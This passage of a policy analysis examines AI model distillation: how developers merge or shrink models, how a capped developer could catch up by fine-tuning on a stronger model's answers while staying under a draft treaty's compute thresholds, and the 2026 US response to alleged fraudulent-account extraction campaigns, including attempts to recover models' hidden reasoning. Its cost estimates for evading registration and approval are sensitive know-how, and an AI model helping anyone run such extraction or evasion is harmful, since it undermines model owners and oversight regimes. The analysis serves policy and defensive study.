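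The new ability came from the specialists' reinforcement learning, but sending each question to the right specialist would not always give a user the same results. Many tasks need several skills at once, such as writing a program to test a mathematical idea, and no single specialist would handle those well.

Distillation may not be essential to the merger either. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on text the specialists wrote works as well as having them grade the student, and that averaging the specialists' parameters recovers most of the gains. A rule against on-policy distillation would therefore do little to hinder developers, because they could combine their specialists in other ways.

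These reports show that a company can use distillation to make its best model without copying anyone else's, but none of them documents an advance in the frontier. DeepSeek claimed that its strongest V4 model was the best open model at release, but estimated from reasoning tests that it was three to six months behind the leading closed models. The companies at the frontier publish much less about their training, though nothing in the method would stop them from using distillation in the same way.

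Copying a stronger model in this way can fail. In one experiment, *MOPD* replaced the mathematics specialist for a 30-billion-parameter student with an outside model almost eight times larger. On the two tests most affected, the student's scores fell from 51.5 to 45.6 and from 65.3 to 51.6. With another version of the loss, which compared several likely tokens at each step, both scores fell below 1. The outside teacher was better at mathematics, but its probabilities were too different from the student's for the student to follow. A student can still learn from such a teacher's text, as the R1 students did.

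According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 combines distillation with a reward for the final outcome, which is added to the teachers' grades so that no single teacher's ability limits the student. Any improvement beyond the teachers would then come from the outcome reward, as it does when a model trains against a verifier.

### Teachers that the public never uses

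A developer can also distill its best public model from a teacher it keeps private. In April 2025 Meta said that Llama 4 Maverick, the strongest model it was releasing, was trained partly by distillation from Behemoth, a much larger model still in training. Developers have good reason to distill into a smaller model, since Busbridge and colleagues note that running a model typically costs far more over its lifetime than pretraining it. They also list Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that distillation during pretraining has improved.

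In such a case, distillation improves the best model that people can use without improving the best model in existence. The advance came when the developer trained the private teacher, and distillation then brought much of it to customers. A rule based only on released models would attribute the advance to the student's training run and might miss the teacher's larger one.

### Distillation and the cost of running models

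Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation matters more for running models than for training them. Gundlach and other researchers estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year, and Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that developers distil from them, and these soon reach a level that used to require a large model.

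The smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 save money per token, but they save proportionally less per answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens where an older model wrote a few hundred, so a distilled model that costs a tenth as much per token could cost just as much per problem.

Other improvements also cut running costs. The pretrained version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, on most tests while using 13 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. DeepSeek credits the architecture, data and training methods for this result, which precedes the stage in which specialist models teach the student. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's compute for each new token, mainly because of a new architecture. Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert on this subject, does not measure how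 much of the threefold fall comes from distillation.

His explanation also needs something besides distillation to keep the cost falling. Let k be the factor by which distillation reduces the cost of reaching a given quality:

running cost = (cost without distillation) / k

If developers adopt a method with a k of 10, costs fall tenfold once. Applying the same method again the next year, to the same teacher and the same size of student, saves nothing more. For distillation alone to cut costs threefold every year for four years, k would have to grow 81-fold.

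Byrnes would presumably answer that teachers keep improving, which lets small models do things they could not do before. On that view, costs keep falling partly because distillation passes progress at the frontier on to smaller models. The capacity gap suggests that better teachers will eventually stop helping a student of a fixed size. If a cap on training stopped new teachers from appearing, distillation would lower running costs only until small models had learned what they could from existing teachers.

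Better methods could extend that period. For example, grading a student's own answers can teach it things it did not learn from the same teacher's text. Distillation research would matter more under a cap than it does now, because a developer could no longer get a better student just by waiting for a better teacher.

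## Catching up by distillation under a training cap

Suppose the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is in force. Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing one further. Companies still serve the models they trained earlier, and anyone can still run the open-weight ones. A developer whose own models are well behind these wants to catch up by distilling from them.

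The developer has two main options. In Run A, it fine-tunes an existing open-weight model on a stronger model's answers. In Run B, it pretrains a small new model to match the stronger model's probabilities for every token.

### Run A: fine-tuning on 800,000 answers

The developer starts with an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters and 800,000 answers from a teacher, about as many as DeepSeek used for its R1 students. If the answers average 8,000 tokens (an assumption, since DeepSeek's averaged about 5,400), the total is 6.4 billion tokens. One pass over them takes

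6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

One pass of training would use about an eighth of the computation that requires approval. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, 16 chips would finish in a little over two days and cost about $1,700 at $2 per chip-hour. Three passes would take about a week and still need no approval.

If the teacher uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as R1 does, writing the answers takes

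2 × 37 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

None of this counts as training under the draft. Generating the answers would take longer than the figure suggests, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. The 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for creating its data would take 13 days on 16 chips. The whole project would therefore take about 15 days and cost about $12,000, excluding salaries.

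The developer would not have to register its chips, because the draft requires registration only for clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an added memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s. Fine-tuning a model of this size with a common optimiser needs roughly 500 gigabytes plus working space, so it would fit within that limit. R1 would also fit, at one byte per parameter.

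*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys several groups that distilled R1 into smaller models by training them on mathematics and programming problems with checked answers from R1. Some of these groups published their data, so another developer could train on it without querying R1.

### Run B: pretraining against a teacher

For Run B, the developer trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B:

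6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is below the ceiling, so the developer could go ahead if inspectors approved the run and the list of approved techniques included distillation. The run would take more than three and a half years on sixteen chips, so the developer would have to use a registered cluster. On a thousand chips, it would take about three weeks.

Scoring all that text with the same teacher would take another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the student's own training and above the ceiling by itself. Whether the scoring counts toward the ceiling may depend on how the developer organises the work. If the teacher runs inside the training program, an inspector could argue that scoring is part of the process that changes the student's parameters. If the developer calculates and stores the teacher's probabilities in advance, the scoring looks like ordinary inference.

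Storing the probabilities of 100,000 possible tokens at every position would take about 3 million terabytes. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens would reduce that to about 4,000 terabytes, which a large data centre could hold. Busbridge and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut to reduce the overhead.

Run B may gain little from distillation, because ordinary pretraining catches up given enough text, especially for small models. Run B uses 29 times as much text as the longest runs by Busbridge and colleagues, so the developer might get an equally good model without a teacher. Run A is the more serious gap in the agreement, because it takes about a six-hundredth of Run B's compute and teaches a way of reasoning that is rare in web text.

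### What the students would learn

Run A would probably transfer most of the teacher's ability on short, self-contained problems. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored within ten points of R1 on the mathematics, science and programming tests described earlier.

The student can make up some of the difference by using more compute when it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that taking the student's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 72.6 to 83.3 per cent, above R1's average of 79.8 with one attempt. If the answers are equally long, this takes about 55 times as much compute per problem as one R1 attempt. Voting works only when answers are easy to compare, and it also raises R1's score, to 86.7 per cent.

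The gap between teacher and student is likely to be larger on long tasks, where mistakes accumulate. Suppose the teacher gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and the student 98 per cent, and neither can recover from a mistake. On a task with 100 steps, the teacher succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the student 13 per cent. Real systems can often correct their mistakes, which makes the gap smaller than in this example, but a student that scores close to its teacher on short problems can still do much worse on long tasks.

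Even a perfect copy of R1's reasoning might not help much with software engineering. R1 scored about twice as high on the AIME, a mathematics competition, as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the long reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, R1 led by only 49.2 per cent to 42.0 per cent.

Student models can learn long tasks if developers train them on such tasks. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) starts with small models that reason well about single problems but are weak on long tasks, and shows that they can learn from a record of the teacher's actions without seeing its reasoning. The training also penalises the student for drifting from its original behaviour on prompts from another field, because learning a new skill can damage old ones.

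How much of the gap remains depends heavily on the method. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested students in text simulations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the students ran out of turns in a third of the household and science tasks and in more than half of the shopping tasks. The teacher could finish from the positions the students had reached, but its token-by-token grades did not discourage them from delaying. When the researchers gave the teacher an example of itself finishing the task before it graded, students trained on the new grades ran out of turns about half as often.

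*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the teacher model step in where it and the student disagree. The gains were largest on tasks where later steps depend on much earlier ones. On the simulated science tasks, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 10.1 points higher than it did with the best competing method.

A stronger teacher does not always help. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse under ordinary on-policy distillation with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. Giving some steps more weight than others reversed the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in which small students learn more from a weaker model's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long reasoning. The student in Run A is much larger than these students and could probably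 learn more.

Neither run would transfer all of the teacher's knowledge. Run A's answers would mostly concern mathematics and programming, so the student would depend on its own pretraining for facts about other subjects. Phi-4 had the same weakness. Run B would cover every subject in the text, but a model with 8 billion parameters can store only a limited number of facts, and ordinary web text contains few complete records of long tasks.

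The best evidence that the gap on long tasks can be small comes from an experiment that involved no training. *D-Skill* (2026) turned records of a teacher's work into written instructions and gave them to the student. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, the instructions raised the score of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 28.0 to 71.7 per cent, while its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 79.3 per cent. Across the spreadsheet tasks and simulated household chores, they closed 83 to 95 per cent of the gap between student and teacher for every pair of models tested. On chess puzzles, they closed 75 per cent.

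Instructions for one kind of work, such as spreadsheets, will not make a student model better at everything, and somebody has to prepare new ones for each kind. But a cap on training cannot limit the use of such instructions.

### Counting the teacher's compute

One remedy is to count the compute spent on the teacher. The table shows how this would affect the two runs if the teacher took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, as R1's base model did.

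| What officials count | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only, as in the draft | 1.2 × 10^21, no approval needed | 7.2 × 10^23, approval needed |
| Also the teacher's inference | 1.7 × 10^21, no approval needed | 1.8 × 10^24, prohibited |
| Also the teacher's pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24, prohibited | 5.1 × 10^24, prohibited |

Counting inference would stop Run B in its planned form. The developer could get back under the ceiling by cutting the text to about 8 trillion tokens or choosing a teacher that uses about 9 billion parameters per token. Run A would still need no approval unless the teacher wrote at least 19 answers for every one the developer kept.

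Counting the teacher's pretraining compute toward the cap would stop both runs, but it would also stop a hospital from fine-tuning a tiny model on a hundred of R1's answers. Officials could instead divide the teacher's pretraining compute among its students. With a thousand students, each one's share would be 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, but nobody knows in advance how many students a published model will have.

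Either rule would be hard to enforce, because officials would have to know which of a model's outputs later became training data. A company might use a model to answer customers' questions and decide a year later to train on the answers. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the developer can run it on its own unregistered chips, and officials would have to rely on the developer's word.

### Lowering the thresholds

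Officials would see Run A if the approval threshold fell from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP. But Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips partly because a cluster that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, even under favourable conditions, and it would reach 10^21 in about 18 hours. To restore the one-week margin, states would have to register any cluster with more than about two chips. Scher and colleagues consider a limit of eight, but warn that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

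The lower threshold would also cover much ordinary research, including the longest experiments behind FineWeb and possibly AlphaGeometry's training. Inspectors would have to be on site to approve each such run. A developer could still avoid this requirement by training a smaller student. Training an 8-billion-parameter student for one pass over the same answers takes only 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

Stopping Run B would require a ceiling below 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would also prohibit ordinary pretraining at that scale. Some developers might then train in secret by linking small unregistered clusters over the internet. MIRI considers this detectable for frontier models because it would take tens of thousands of sites, and a technician could report any one of them.

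Run B would need far fewer clusters. About 60 clusters of 16 chips could train the student in three weeks if slow connections caused no delay. In practice the developer would need more, as well as chips for the teacher. The new memory limit would hardly matter, because the whole student fits easily on one cluster.

Open-weight models also weaken lower thresholds. The draft's limit on further training is meant to prevent large modifications of these models, but it allows about 80 times the compute of Run A, which would probably turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoner. Compute is therefore a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model when a good teacher supplies the data.

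### Limiting bulk access

Companies that serve closed models could limit how much text each customer receives. With a limit of 10 million tokens a day, a developer would need 21 accounts for about a month to collect the data for Run A. Stricter limits and identity checks would make this harder but would also burden customers who translate documents or write software on a large scale.

Companies can also withhold a model's probabilities, which Run B needs, and hide its reasoning, which would make Run A's data less useful. But the result in *CoT-Proxy* suggests that hiding the reasoning would not stop students from learning long tasks, because customers can still record the model's actions.

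Scher and colleagues mention the broader option of banning countries outside the agreement from using models through APIs, the interfaces that let programs send requests to a model. Such a ban could pressure governments to join, but it would also cut off businesses and researchers who have no plans to train a model.

None of these limits on access apply to an open-weight teacher, because users run it themselves. The limits can therefore protect only the few months' lead that closed models have over open ones. Under a cap, that lead might last much longer, since developers could no longer overtake today's closed models by training larger ones. The limits could then be more useful than they are now, but only until somebody leaked or published a leading model's parameters.

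### Licensing students

A government could require a licence to train on a stronger model's output or to publish the resulting student model. This would add little for Run B, since inspectors can already examine the training data and ask for the finished model. Inspectors would still not see Run A, because the draft provides for testing only models from training runs that developers have declared.

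Licensing would be easier to enforce when student models are published, because websites that host models could refuse unlicensed ones. But a developer planning to break the agreement would keep its student private.

Defining a student would also be hard, because most models trained on recent web text have probably learned from some answers written by other models, as DeepSeek's base model did. Requiring a licence for all of them would cover nearly the whole field, while requiring one only for deliberate distillation would mean having to prove intent.

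Delaying or refusing licences would also hold back useful models. Busbridge and colleagues point out that small, capable models reduce running costs and carbon emissions and allow more people to study AI safety. They also acknowledge that such models make it cheaper to spread targeted misinformation. Once a licensed student model's parameters are public, an unlicensed developer can use that model as the next teacher.

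### Whether catching up threatens the agreement

Catching up by distillation does not by itself bring superintelligence closer, because the student usually remains less capable than its teacher, and states have already agreed to let the teacher run. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI. If the only aim is to keep the frontier from advancing, restricting distillation would achieve little and would deprive many people of cheaper models.

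Whether an agreement holds also depends on how many groups could break it. Suppose five developers work near the frontier, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of secretly exceeding the limits. The chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent a year. With 50 developers, it is about 39 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative and overstate the danger from small groups. A group with 16 chips and a good student model would still need thousands more chips to train a much stronger model by current methods, and distillation does not help it get them.

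But a good student model could help such a group find better methods, and research on methods needs few chips and is hard to detect. Scher and colleagues did not see this as an obvious danger with the models of August 2025, but they warn that monitoring will get harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect.

Reinforcement learning might also improve the student beyond what it learned from its teacher. After Run A, the developer could use another 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP before needing approval. That is enough for reinforcement learning on about 5.7 million 8,000-token answers, slightly more than DeepSeek appears to have used for its comparison model of the same size. DeepSeek says that reinforcement learning could substantially improve its students. Even then, a 32-billion-parameter model would probably remain behind the best closed models.

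The growing number of capable groups therefore matters more for an agreement meant to last decades than for a short pause, because a long agreement gives each group more time to find better methods. None of the four remedies reliably prevents Run A when the teacher is an open-weight model. States negotiating such an agreement would have to assume that anyone with 16 chips can nearly match the best published model on short problems, and set the other limits accordingly. They would also have a strong reason to decide early whether developers may publish the parameters of their strongest models.

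## Banning distillation methods or banning acts of distillation: the US debate of 2026

In 2026 the White House, Congress and US security agencies began to act against unauthorised distillation. American AI companies had accused Chinese rivals of training on the output of closed American models without permission. The government's measures would punish unauthorised copying without restricting the technique itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead restricts research on methods, no matter who owns the models involved.

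### The accusations and the response

In February, OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China, reporting evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from American laboratories (Defense One, 2026). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

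On 15 April, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's page on the bill (2026). The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. Asia Times quotes him accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, though he named no company. In another memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

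Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's output, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. DeepSeek had already said that its base model picked up some of OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages.

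The most detailed accusations came in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

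Some of the dates in the advisory conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period had ended. DeepSeek had also released R1 in January 2025, though the agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

That month, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to it in ten days. On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a July campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. At the campaign's peak, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted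 large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether a single group was responsible for all of it.

A Republican and a Democrat introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in the House on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Six months after the White House memorandum, the bill's sponsors still thought the government needed an agreed definition.

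On 20 November, OpenAI described stronger safeguards in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

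Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee's unanimous vote suggests that the new Congress could take up a similar bill.

### What the measures prohibit

None of these texts treats distillation as wrong in itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", and OpenAI calls it common. In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, had also distinguished adversarial distillation from authorised distillation, which its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills between models.

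The House bill contains the most exact definition. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to copy it or to train or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

- it circumvents access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
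- it violates terms of use that specifically prohibit training another model on the output.

Under the bill, training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's express permission is not an attack. The bill describes authorised training as "a legitimate research method".

What counts as an attack therefore depends largely on the model owner's terms. Suppose a company in Canada trains a small model on 800,000 answers from an American company's model. The bill treats this as an attack if the American company's terms forbid it, and does not apply if they allow it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill in principle, objects that the definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service.

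The Canadian company could fall under the bill because an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person or organisation that carries out such an attack, as well as those based in China, Russia and other designated countries. An American company that did the same would not be covered. The bill also protects only closed models with American owners. The advisory lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI has published that model's parameters, so training on its answers would not be an attack under the bill.

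The bill's penalties would apply to organisations. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. Officials would also decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The bill would not recall student models that companies have already trained or restrict research on better ways to distil.

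### Why existing law covers only part of it

Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that distillation without permission "is not obviously illegal". Four areas of law might apply, but each has a gap.

Copyright protects only works with human authors, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). A model's answers therefore generally have no protection, and a competitor can train on them without infringing copyright. Even if the answers were protected, training on them might be lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a district court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

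Trade secret law protects only information that is kept secret. A model's parameters may qualify, but the company sends the model's answers to any customer who asks. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers a partial analogy. The defendants had a hacker copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and the court reasoned that using a bot to collect more quotes than a person feasibly could might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But someone who pays for a model's answers has express permission to request them, and Tiwari considers it an open question whether scale alone can make requesting them improper.

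Contract law is the most direct remedy, because the major providers' terms forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models. But the terms bind only the customers who accept them, so they may not bind a developer that buys a collection of outputs from a data broker.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but a customer with a valid account has access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully obtain information do not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose.

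Tiwari's example is a customer who pays and uses a genuine account. The Chinese companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts, so contract and computer-access law would fit their conduct better. The harder problem there is enforcing an American judgment against a company in China, which is a reason to prefer sanctions to lawsuits. Tiwari is more concerned about domestic distillation, which neither H.R. 8283 nor the BLADE Act, a Senate bill introduced in August, would cover. Tiwari proposes a narrow federal law against systematic, large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model. The law would not affect legitimate research, compatibility testing or benchmarking.

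### How much capability the campaigns transferred

The accusers give many figures for how much output Chinese companies collected, but few for how much it improved their models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends partly on the number of outputs and the compute available to train the student model.

Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base. That is too little to replace pretraining, but the R1 students learned to reason from far less data. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is therefore plausible for post-training but much less so for the whole process. A compute cap would do little to prevent training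 on these exchanges. One pass over all 32 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios says that foreign companies cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models but produce similar ones to sell at a lower price. The R1 students fit that description, since none matched their teacher.

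The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains each time they distil a new generation of American models, and that these gains accumulate just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. It cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If distillation gives a laboratory its first useful AI research assistant, the benefit could exceed what test scores show. But M2.7 is an example of this only if it owes that ability to distillation, which MiniMax's claim does not establish.

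OpenAI has tested how much a student model gains from seeing a teacher's full reasoning, since customers normally see only a summary. It trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other learned from what a customer sees, which includes the final answers, the summaries and the teacher's use of software tools. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning and compared them on cybersecurity tests.

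According to a Spanish press account, OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually performed better after the first stage. After reinforcement learning, it did better only when the students could answer with the most compute OpenAI tested. With less compute, the student trained on visible outputs did better.

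OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber-attack capabilities. The result modestly supports that conclusion. The lead that remained appeared at the highest level of compute, which a well-funded attacker would be most likely to use. At lower levels, a developer that could afford the reinforcement learning could do at least as well without the hidden reasoning. The comparison also measures only what the full reasoning adds, not how much both students learned from the teacher's visible work. If they learned a lot from it, most of the transfer would still occur with the reasoning hidden.

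### The two kinds of ban compared

A ban on methods would prohibit developers from using or improving distillation, while a ban on acts would prohibit only the unauthorised use of someone else's model. The table applies both bans to five cases, using H.R. 8283 as the example of a ban on acts.

| Case | Ban on methods | Ban on acts |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory merges its own specialist models into one student | Prohibited | Allowed |
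| A university trains a model on answers from an open-weight model | Prohibited | Allowed |
| A researcher publishes a more efficient way to distil | Prohibited | Allowed |
| A Chinese company trains on a closed American model against its terms | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An American company does the same | Prohibited | Outside the bill, but possibly a breach of contract |

A ban on distillation methods would come very late. Researchers published an early version of distillation in 2006, Hinton and two colleagues gave it its current name in 2015, and major laboratories now use it internally. Inspectors would also struggle to recognise distillation. When a student model learns from another model's written answers, developers use the same training program as they do for human text, and only the origin of the text makes it distillation.

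A ban on acts avoids these problems but depends on detection. Detection is easier when the teacher model belongs to someone else, because its owner can see the requests and has a commercial reason to look for suspicious ones. When a laboratory distils its own model, people outside it may not know.

Detection will also flag innocent customers. Suppose distillers hold 24,000 of a company's 10 million accounts, and its detector flags 99 per cent of these and 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 23,800 distillers and 10,000 honest customers, so nearly a third of flagged accounts would be honest. The bill would let officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of queries, but a firm that tests models commercially may also send many structured queries. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so a customer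 flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

Better distillation methods also weaken a ban on acts over time. Suppose detection reliably stops a campaign after 100,000 answers, and training a good student model takes 800,000. If researchers find a way to learn as much from a tenth of the answers, a campaign will need only 80,000 and will succeed before anyone stops it. Better methods weaken a cap on training compute in the same way. Brockman says in Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* that solving distillation is ultimately "a technical question", but techniques for copying models can improve as well as techniques for preventing it.

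### Halting the frontier or slowing diffusion

A ban on unauthorised distillation would add little to an agreement meant to stop frontier AI from advancing. The leading developer has no better outside model to copy, and it doesn't need permission to distil its own. It could merge specialist models into a stronger general one, or train a public model on the outputs of a larger private one, without breaking the ban.

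Such an agreement would have to restrict methods, but banning distillation by name would be a poor choice. A ban would deprive the public of cheaper models, and developers have other ways to merge their specialist models. It would make more sense to restrict research that substantially improves distillation, along with other research that advances capabilities, and to let developers keep using the published technique below the training cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close because it restricts improvements to methods and gives officials a list of techniques to approve for larger runs.

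A ban on acts of distillation suits an agreement meant to slow diffusion better than a ban on methods. It targets the transfer of capability from a few closed models to other developers, and leaves companies free to make cheaper models for their own customers. George Whitesides, the Democratic sponsor of the NIST bill, argues that every month of delay is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". OpenAI adds that a student model, even one weaker than its teacher, can learn a dangerous skill without the safeguards that limit how people use the teacher.

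The delay might be short. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, Kimi K3 already has some of Claude Fable 5's capabilities. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's parameters, so any developer can train on its answers without sending requests to Anthropic. H.R. 8283 would not cover that training, because Kimi K3 is neither closed nor American. A ban on acts of distillation can therefore slow the spread of capabilities only until a student model is published, unless it also restricts such publication.

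The American measures would also need changes before they could form part of an agreement with China, like the one Scher and colleagues propose. The House bill protects American models from foreign companies but does not protect Chinese models from American companies. A reciprocal rule could protect any closed model whose owner forbids distillation, but both governments would then have to act against their own companies on evidence from a foreign rival.

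## Research effort under a compute limit: Chinese developers and chip controls

The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips more than three years before it acted against distillation. Those restrictions are the closest real case to a compute cap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the restrictions forced Chinese developers to pioneer more efficient methods. If a cap on training had the same effect, and developers put much of the extra effort into data, a research ban that exempted data work would undo part of what the cap achieved.

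### How a cap changes the value of selection

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter shows why a capped developer might turn to data. At that ratio, the standard formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

The amount of text a developer needs therefore grows only with the square root of compute. The table compares a run at the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues with one 500 times larger. The last column gives each run's training text as a share of the 240-trillion-token pool that Li and colleagues assembled from Common Crawl.

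| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.8% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 17% |

The capped developer can be 22 times as selective. The contrast is sharper in practice because most of the pool is spam or duplicates. The Olmo team had about 9 trillion tokens after cleaning. A capped developer could train on the best fifth of a collection that size, while the larger run would have to go through all of it four and a half times. A developer with plenty of compute therefore also has reason to work on data, but it mostly needs more text, either from new sources or generated by models, while the capped developer mostly needs better selection.

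Many developers now train on more tokens per parameter than this arithmetic assumes. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 for each of the 49 billion parameters the model uses per token. At that ratio, a run at the ceiling would take 10.6 trillion tokens, more than the Olmo team's whole cleaned collection, leaving little room for stricter filtering. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) instead applies the rule to all of a model's parameters, including those not used for a given token. That predicts 13.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used. The architecture developers choose therefore partly determines how much a cap favours filtering.

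### What the chip controls limited

In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 chips to mainland China. It developed the H800 for China to comply with this first set of US rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1. The US government extended the ban to the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and to the H20 in April 2025, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025).

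The H800's main handicap was bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek compensated by improving how it divided training among chips. This was systems engineering rather than data work, and a limit on total FLOP would not have created the same problem.

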